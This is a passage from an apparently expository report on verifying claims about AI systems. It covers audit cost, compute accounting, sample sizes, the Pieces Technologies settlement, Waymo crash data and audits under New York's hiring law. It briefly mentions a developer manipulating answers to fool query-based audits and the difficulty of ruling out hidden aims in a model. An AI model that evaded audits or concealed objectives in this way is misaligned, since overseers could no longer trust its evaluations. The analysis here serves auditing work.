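An attempt cost $12.21 on average and a confirmed reproduction $66, which almost any buyer could afford. But a failed attempt is only weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 90 of every 100 papers are right, and an agent reproduces 41 of those and none of the wrong ones. Then 49 of its 59 failures are on correct papers. A success is good evidence for a claim, but after a failure an expert usually has to check the paper, and the expert's time will probably cost more than the agent's attempt.

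A larger exercise had similar problems. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* aimed to use coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper at another large conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, about 12 per cent. They falsified or contested at least one claim in 23 per cent of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

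### Secrecy, cheating, cost and shelf life

Developers have good reasons to protect patients' records, trade secrets and security details. Protecting them usually limits who can check a claim and where, rather than making the check impossible. For example, auditors can read files on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, and cryptography can sometimes make reading the files unnecessary. Everyone else then has to trust the auditors or the cryptography.

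A company can cheat most easily when it controls the only means of access to the system. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that altering a few answers may be enough to hide unfairness from a query-based audit.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lightest of their four levels and several million dollars a year at the most demanding. The developer can sometimes do more of the work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model's owner runs the full set of evaluations and the auditor verifies a small part. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor needs about 100 evaluations where the owner needs 10,000, which is a large saving if a radiologist has to judge each one.

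Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about a live product can become misleading within days or weeks, so a three-month audit may end up assessing a version no longer on sale. Claims about past events, such as how much computing a training run used, don't become outdated in this way.

### Four claims, graded

| Claim | Grade | Access needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 90 per cent accurate on test set T" | Checkable | Queries, the test set and its correct answers | The model may have trained on the test set |
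| "No personal data was used in training" | Outsiders can sometimes refute it but cannot confirm it | All the training data, and proof that it is all | Showing that nothing is missing |
| "Training used less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations" | Partly checkable | Computing records, code and visits to data centres | Chips that the records leave out |
| "The model is safe" | Not checkable as worded | No access would be enough | No agreed meaning |

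The accuracy claim can be checked because the test set specifies in advance which cases count and which answers are right. Anyone with the test set and access to the model can repeat the measurement. If the questions were public, a checker would also need the training data to rule out that the model had memorised the answers.

The personal data claim is also harder to check than it looks. Outsiders can try to find out what a model was trained on through membership inference, which tests whether the model predicts a particular text unusually well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't support an accusation. The accuser would have to show that a model which had never seen the text would rarely do so well on it. That requires training comparison models without the text, but outsiders don't know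 the rest of the training data and can't afford the training. Comparing the model's results with those on text written after its training doesn't work either, because newer text differs in its dates and subjects.

The owner of the data can get better evidence by preparing for it. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. A model that had not trained on an article would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of rating its number as more likely than every other. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence hidden watermarks and long passages that a tester gets the model to reproduce. All three methods can show that a text was in the training data, but not that a text was absent, let alone that all personal data was. An auditor with the full dataset could search it, but would have to know that it was complete. And since personal data means anything about an identifiable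 person, a dataset gathered from the web will almost certainly contain some.

The computing claim matters because of EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations matches the most advanced models, which puts it in the class with "systemic risk". PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines let developers estimate the figure from chip use or the model's design, to within 30 per cent. A developer that declares 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> could therefore have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold. Claims well below the threshold are easier to support.

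An inspector who doesn't trust the estimate can try compute accounting, a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The data centre logs what its chips did, and the inspector verifies enough of the log that the remaining hours are too few to hide a violation. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At a plausible speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, reaching the threshold takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The company says it used 4 million to train the model and 17.6 million to serve customers. The model reached the threshold only if at least 2.9 million of the reported customer hours went into training it, so the inspector has to confirm about 14.7 million of those hours.

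One way to confirm hours is to rerun a sample of the logged jobs. This would cost far less than repeating all the declared training, which would cost $8 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed. But Scher and Thiergart consider sampling very difficult between rival states, because both sides would have to trust the computers used for the reruns.

Accounting also covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. They expect searches for hidden computing to become intractable as the threshold falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. This is a serious problem for a treaty. A company under domestic law is more likely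 to have unreported computing in a rented cloud than in a secret data centre, and invoices would help inspectors find it. Brundage and colleagues expect that in less demanding audits, auditors will have to trust the company's figure.

"The model is safe" is too vague to check directly. Bloomfield and colleagues consider even "adequately safe" too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, and would break it down into smaller claims in an assurance case. Some of these will be easy to check, such as a refusal rate on a named set of dangerous requests, but others, such as the absence of hidden aims, will not. If the argument for safety depends on a claim that is hard to check, good results on the other claims can't make up for it.

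### Claims that something never happens

One counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, but no number of passed tests proves it. If 10,000 prompts fail to make a chatbot reveal a customer's address, the next one still might. One demonstration is enough to prove a claim that something can happen. Seth and Sankarapu accordingly treat a model's behaviour as enough evidence that it has a capability, but not that it has no hidden objective.

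The exception is a closed record, such as a complete access log, which an auditor can read to the last line. Outside such cases, the developer does better to offer a weaker claim that somebody can check. For the chatbot and the addresses, there are several candidates:

- **A rate:** "It reveals an address in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations of this kind." A large enough sample can support this, though it concedes that some leaks may happen.
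- **A search:** "Five specialists spent 40 hours each trying to extract an address, and failed." The reader can judge whether a real attacker would try harder.
- **A source:** "All training data came from these six datasets, and an auditor searched them with software that finds 98 per cent of addresses." This replaces a claim about what was left out with one about what went in. If the datasets held a million addresses, though, the search would miss 20,000.
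- **A barrier:** "The chatbot has no connection to the customer database." Engineers can check this by inspecting ordinary software.

The source claim still needs proof that the list of datasets is complete. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching devices to AI chips to keep verifiable records of training, which might one day provide that proof. A barrier is usually the best choice where one is possible, because checking it doesn't require understanding what goes on inside the model. However, the barrier covers only the database, so the model could still output an address it memorised in training. A barrier also doesn't help when the dangerous output is the product itself, as with wrong medical advice from a medical chatbot. In that case, the developer has to use a rate or a search instead.

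## How many cases a test needs

A claim such as "reveals an address in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations" gives a checker something to count. The checker then has to decide how many conversations to test, and rarer failures require more. If a chatbot passes 100 tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be almost 3 per cent.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of all cases, and a checker draws n cases at random. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A checker who has seen no failures wants the largest p that is still plausible. By convention, that is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

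(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. For 99 per cent confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

A failure during the test doesn't sink the claim, but it raises the number of cases needed.

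| Failures found | 95 per cent upper bound | Cases needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The checker has to pick a row before starting. If a developer plans 3,000 conversations, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,700, it gets two chances to pass. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations would then pass between 7 and 8 per cent of the time, rather than 5 per cent.

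A good system is also more likely to fail a short test than a long one. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 conversations easily meets the claim, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, compared with a 57 per cent chance of failing no more than five times in 10,500. A developer that is confident in its product may therefore prefer to pay for the longer test.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and come from the population the claim covers. Testers often break the first assumption without noticing. If they write 300 prompts and run each one ten times, they have 3,000 conversations. But if the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, those conversations provide only about as much information as 300 would, and the bound is 1 in 100.

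### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading content that the software presents as fact. The figure doesn't specify 100,000 of what. If the unit is a single statement and a summary contains 20 of them, one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error and the claim would still be true.

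If the unit is a whole summary, the rule of three means the company would need about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error. At five minutes each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one full-time reader, and five minutes is not long to compare a summary with a patient's record. Pieces had announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so the expensive part is having qualified people read them.

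Readers also miss some errors. If they catch 80 per cent of severe errors, a true rate of 1 per 100,000 will look like 0.8 per 100,000, and the company will need about 375,000 clean summaries, which will take more than 31,000 hours to read. It can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in the summaries and counting how many the readers find.

Refuting the claim could take far less work. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 summaries would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one severe error. Checking them would take 250 hours, about six weeks for one reader. A single error would be strong evidence against the claim, because at the advertised rate there is only a 3 per cent chance of finding any in 3,000. If the hospital found none, the result would support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 1,000", which is a hundred times weaker than the advertised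 one but might be enough for some uses.

The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated Pieces and alleged that it had made deceptive claims about accuracy while at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with patient data in real time. The office considered the advertised rates "likely inaccurate", which leaves the true rate open. They settled in September 2024 through an "assurance of voluntary compliance". Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) reports that Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The company must tell customers more clearly how to use its products and how they could cause harm. It must also prominently explain what its advertised metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have a third party substantiate them.

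Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused the Attorney General's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. The company told HIPAA Journal that the agreement runs for five years and that the office can rescind it after one year, on request. It also said it was working on a way to classify hallucinations by risk, which the industry lacks. A hospital that receives the new disclosures should still ask how many summaries people read and how many errors they were likely to miss.

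### Fairness ratios and small groups

Fairness claims compare two rates, and each has its own uncertainty. If a hiring tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.80. New York City's hiring law makes employers publish ratios of this kind. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool is exactly at the threshold.

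As with a gap in percentage points, the uncertainty depends on how many people were tested. For a ratio, the usual method works with the logarithm, whose standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is

√[(1 − a)/(na) + (1 − b)/(mb)]

where a and b are the two selection rates and n and m are the sizes of the groups. With 100 men and 100 women, this is √(0.010 + 0.015), or about 0.158. Multiplying by 1.96, for 95 per cent confidence, and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of 1.36. The interval therefore runs from 0.80 ÷ 1.36 to 0.80 × 1.36, or from about 0.59 to 1.09. All four tests in this table produce a ratio of exactly 0.80:

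| Men tested | Women tested | Men selected | Women selected | 95 per cent interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 16 | 0.55 to 1.17 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 0.60 to 1.07 |

With 100 people in each group, the tool might be selecting women at little more than half the rate of men, or at a slightly higher rate than men. With 2,000 in each, the test clearly shows a gap, but not whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths. Even if the measured ratio were 0.85, the test would need about 2,500 people in each group for the interval to exclude 0.80.

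Including 2,000 men in the test with 40 women barely narrows the interval, because the smaller group contributes nearly all the uncertainty. In the last test both groups are large, but the tool selects only 5 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women. The interval is almost as wide as with 100 people in each group, because its width depends roughly on the number selected. Many employers shortlist few of their applicants, so even a large test can leave the ratio very uncertain.

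For a small minority, one employer's data may never be enough. If ten people from a group apply and the tool selects four, the ratio to a majority rate of 50 per cent is 0.80. One more selection would make it 1.00, and one fewer would make it 0.60. Neither the company nor a critic should report such a result as a pass or a failure for that group. Chance also produces false alarms. If a tool's underlying selection rate is 45 per cent for both groups, a test with 100 people in each will show a ratio below 0.80 in one direction or the other about one time in seven.

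The seller of the tool can pool results from several employers or several years, though this may hide a problem at one employer or in one year. A tester can instead submit the same application twice, changing only the name. Because the applications are otherwise identical, a smaller test can detect bias, but only bias triggered by the name. At a minimum, the company should publish the number of people tested and selected in each group so that readers can calculate the interval themselves.

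### Audits that can stop at any time

So far the checker has fixed the number of cases in advance, but auditors often look at results as they arrive, follow up whatever seems suspicious, and stop when they have seen enough or the money runs out. This makes an ordinary statistical test unreliable, because every look is another chance to mistake bad luck for a finding. With ten evenly spaced looks, a standard test designed to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time gives one almost 20 per cent of the time, and if the auditor keeps looking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

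Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a method that tolerates any number of looks. The auditor treats the audit as a series of bets against the developer's claim, starting with a stake of 1. After each case, the auditor multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(x − p)

where p is the highest error rate that the claim allows, x is 1 if the system made an error and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor chooses before seeing the result. If the running product ever reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim. Zhou and colleagues write the multiplier as a ratio of two probabilities, but for right-or-wrong answers it comes to the same thing.

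Suppose a developer claims an error rate of at most 1 per cent and the auditor sets λ at 10. Each error multiplies the stake by 1 + 10 × 0.99, or 10.9, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. After two errors in ten cases, the stake is 10.9 × 10.9 × 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 51, and the auditor can reject the claim. The auditor could have stopped at the second error, because two errors are enough to reject the claim if the second comes by the eighteenth case.

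Checking the results repeatedly does no harm because, when the claim is true, the bets are fair or worse for the auditor. If the system errs in exactly 1 per cent of cases, the average multiplier is 1, and if it errs less often, the average is below 1. No rule for when to stop can make such bets profitable on average. An auditor might, for example, stop when the stake reaches 20. If that happened in more than 5 per cent of audits of true claims, the average final stake would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, the starting stake, which is impossible. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often the auditor checks.

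This flexibility weakens the guarantee. In a test fixed at ten cases, a system with a 1 per cent error rate would make two or more errors only 0.4 per cent of the time. A stake of 51 guarantees only that the chance is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The auditor also has to choose a suitable λ. A λ of 10 is the best bet against a system that errs in about 11 per cent of cases. Against one that errs in 3 per cent, three times the claimed rate, the stake tends to shrink, and the auditor will probably miss the problem. Auditors may change λ in response to earlier results, as long as they do so before the next result comes in.

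This version tests an average error rate, so the auditor must draw cases at random. Zhou and colleagues asked a harder question, whether a system that does well on average fails badly on some kind of case. They test the claim that the system meets a minimum accuracy on every group of cases above a certain size, such as 5 per cent of the total. Their auditor may choose each new case in light of earlier results, because if the claim is true, it holds for whichever group the auditor bets against.

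In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated systems answering 448 science questions from a benchmark called GPQA. Some of the simulated systems were weak in chemistry, with accuracy as low as 25 per cent on some questions, where 85 per cent was required. The automated auditor wasn't given the subject of each question. It used the text of the questions to predict where errors were likely, and updated its prediction after every answer. Across 100 simulated audits of each system, with at most 250 questions per audit, auditors that adapted in this way found the weakness considerably more often than auditors following a fixed plan, which frequently passed flawed systems. An auditor given the location of the weakness in advance could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 questions.

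The second experiment used a real system, a language model that extracts facts such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time, above the 83 per cent that Zhou and colleagues required. But agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across the 28 categories, so a test of the average would have passed a system that did badly in some of them. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the worst categories and needed fewer notes to reject the system than any other method except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

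Passing such an audit is harder, because a stake that never reaches 20 may only mean that the auditor bet badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the auditor a set number of cases in which to search for a failing group. Only then do they start a second running product, which grows when the system does well on the cases the auditor chose. They prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass any sooner. The pass still covers every group only if the auditor would eventually have found a failing group if there were one. The first experiment used simulated errors, and all the experiments used automated auditors, so how well human auditors would do with the method is still unknown.

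### Evidence from the road

Some failures are so rare that a developer can't test for them adequately before release. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

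Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since covered almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82 per cent below its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the benchmark rate. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so any error large enough to matter would have to be in the comparison with human drivers.

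The company builds the benchmark from police crash records and mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. Finally, it raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, which are also down by 82 per cent.

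The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it sets a lower standard for Waymo than a sober, attentive driver would. The 271 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software, not just the latest.

Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed, and it publishes the data behind its figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has also made its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports that driverless car companies must file with the federal government. These include many trivial bumps, so they counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, a rate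 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places (95 per cent interval, 60 to 75 per cent). They thought the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64.

IIHS made its own judgements in its study but relied on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. The study's estimates also become much less precise for small subsets of crashes. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human one, based on two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. There were only three such crashes, too few to show whether Waymo is much safer around cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's longer record is more informative, with 9 crashes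 that injured cyclists compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts.

Waymo's cars have had too few serious crashes for their rate to be measured precisely. Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 crashes against an expected 58. That is strong evidence of an improvement on the average driver, but with only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be a fifth of the measured one or almost three times as high. The result also depends on the comparison group. Miller (2026) quotes a report by Impact NYC, which found that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's existing for-hire cars, but rejects the finding as wrong. Waymo considers the public data on taxis and ride-hailing too limited for a comparison across a wide range of crash types.

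Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show with statistical significance whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, so it includes deaths in its other categories but doesn't report them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

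The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two about 580 million. Even a fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below the human one would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles. The required mileage can also change greatly with the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock used deaths on all American roads, whereas in the IIHS data, which cover city streets, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

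More ambitious claims need far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 per cent. A fleet's owner would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving the fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers. They concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. Waymo's evidence fits that conclusion, because the company collected most of its miles after it began carrying the public.

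In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on a safety engineering mailing list objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Anyone who builds such a car takes precautions, so people already have some confidence in it, and the useful question is how much the miles add. Suppose a car is either as deadly as a human driver or ten times safer. After 100 million miles without a death, a regulator who began 50 per cent sure that the car was safer should be about 73 per cent sure. One who began 90 per cent sure, because of good engineering evidence, should be about 96 per cent sure. The second regulator needs far fewer miles to reach the same confidence, but has to defend the 90 per cent to anyone who doubts it.

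## Who must take part, and what keeps them independent

Most of the engineering evidence that might persuade a regulator to trust a driverless car comes from the company that built it, which also gains the most from that trust. Other claims about machine learning usually have the same problem, because independent reviewers need help from the people who know the system best, and those people have a stake in the outcome.

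### Seven parties to a claim

Take the claim that a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The developer knows what data it trained the model on, which versions it abandoned and which tests went badly. If it won't cooperate, an auditor can only test the tool from outside. But the developer also benefits from a favourable result, which helps it sell the tool.

The deployer, in this case an employer, knows how its recruiters use the tool. One employer may reject everyone who scores below 80, while another uses the same score only to break ties. If the employer takes no part, the auditor may test a way of using the tool that no recruiter follows. But the employer also benefits from a favourable result, which lets it keep software that saves it work and gives it evidence to show a court.

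An auditor can read confidential material from both companies and tell the public which claims that material supports. Without an auditor, outsiders have to rely on what the companies say. The auditor has no product to defend, but it is paid for the audit and usually hopes to be hired again the next year.

Only a regulator can force a company to hand over records and punish it for refusing. Without a regulator, a company that expects to do badly can refuse the audit. But even a regulator benefits from good results, because they suggest that its rules are working and mean it doesn't have to investigate.

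Standards bodies write the definitions and methods that allow two auditors with the same data to reach the same answer. Their members often work for companies that will have to meet the standard and that gain from an easy one. Without a standard, each auditor picks a method, possibly with the client's preferences in mind.

An insurer that covers employers against discrimination suits loses money if it believes a false claim, so it has a reason to want an accurate result. It can also compare losses across many customers and charge more for a tool with a bad record. This gives employers a reason to check their tools, which they would otherwise lack. Zhang and Yu (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, expect insurers to want checks for bias in fields such as health care and finance. However, an insurer loses nothing when a tool unfairly rejects people who never sue, so its interest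 in checking is limited.

Applicants know what happened to them, for example that the test froze when they used a screen reader. They benefit from a favourable audit result only if it is true. If nobody asks them, an audit will miss whatever its metric doesn't measure. But a woman the tool rejected can't see how many men it accepted, so she needs the other parties to find the pattern.

| Step | Who does it | Whose help they need |
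|---|---|---|
| Word the claim | Developer | Deployer, to say which applicants and cut-off scores matter; standards body, for definitions |
| Supply data and access | Developer and deployer | Applicants, to state their sex and race; regulator, if a company refuses |
| Run the test | Auditor | Developer and deployer, to explain the data |
| Judge the result | Auditor | Standards body, for criteria |
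| Publish it | Deployer | Regulator, to keep a public copy |
| Rely on it or challenge it | Applicants, insurer, regulator | Auditor, to state the limits and keep the working papers |
| Correct the tool or the claim | Developer | Deployer, to report failures; regulator, to insist |

### New York's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, Local Law 144. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified.

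The auditor compares the sexes, racial or ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

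The median is a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The ratio in the audit will be 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. The auditor would need the employer's cut-off to calculate this second ratio, and the law doesn't require the employer to disclose the cut-off or the auditor to use it.

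The employer has to find an independent auditor and post a summary of the results on its website. The developer has no duties under the law, because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the training data or how the model works. The auditor may therefore depend on the developer for information that the law doesn't require it to provide. The city's rules also leave much to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't specify how auditors should get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The rules also leave unclear whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

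### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rules narrow this to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors doesn't need an audit, even if a competitor with the same software does. Since outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh a score, the employer effectively decides whether it needs an audit.

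In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits as a job seeker might, searching the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results reveal little about restaurants or warehouses.

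The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email or posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, because outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law but not the ones that break it. The researchers also wrote to employers to ask what the study had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

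An employer whose audit has bad results has a reason to keep it private. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination suit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. The law does not protect employers who publish honestly, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

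Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed, and worried that the loose rules would let less scrupulous firms pick flattering results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

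Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion by covering any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The owners of some tools with little influence on hiring would then have to pay for audits too, but a missing audit would at least be evidence of a violation.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. Some of these researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. The team searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

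The two studies differ on how often the results look bad, and much of the difference comes from whether they count ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, and suspected that employers were publishing the good audits and hiding the rest. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. An audit can contain 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and they fall at random, about 42 per cent of such audits will contain at least one low ratio.

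The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. The 53 per cent figure is consistent with that, so employers may be publishing more of their bad results than Wright and colleagues feared. Some of the low ratios will also be due to chance, especially in small groups. But neither study can show what is in the audits employers withheld.

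Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, its selection rate for women would be 40 in 150, and the ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.20.

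Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit gave the number of unknowns. On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Applicants have no duty to state their sex or race and may fear that the answer will count against them. The auditor could still report, for instance, how the tool treated the unknown group as a whole. If it selected them at about the same rate as everyone else, that could rule out the extreme cases.

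Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids publishing ratios that are mostly noise, but it usually excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. The law doesn't make anyone responsible for combining several years of data to learn how these groups fare.

When an employer has too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data, but the law sets no criteria for acceptable test data. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator instead of the tool, so the audit couldn't detect any bias in the tool. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

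Real data can mislead too, because the rules let several employers pool their records. An employer that joins a pool has to contribute data, but Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies contained identical results for tools made by HireVue. Pooling might explain this. If so, a job seeker who reads JetBlue's audit learns about the tool's average effect across several companies.

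Auditors also calculated the ratios inconsistently. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the law requires. Auditors had interpreted this requirement differently, mostly by leaving some groups out when they looked for the highest rate. An official worked example would probably have prevented this. The audit firm Eticas had related problems when it built software to automate the required tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the impact ratio, the demographic groups covered and the reliability of the data among the issues that need attention.

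Readers also cannot easily follow a tool over time. Gerchick and colleagues found later reports for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one. They recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before using the tool, and that the agency keep a public archive. Filing would make it harder to change a result quietly. It would also show the agency which renewals are missing, though pursuing them would add work for its staff.

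### The state audits the city

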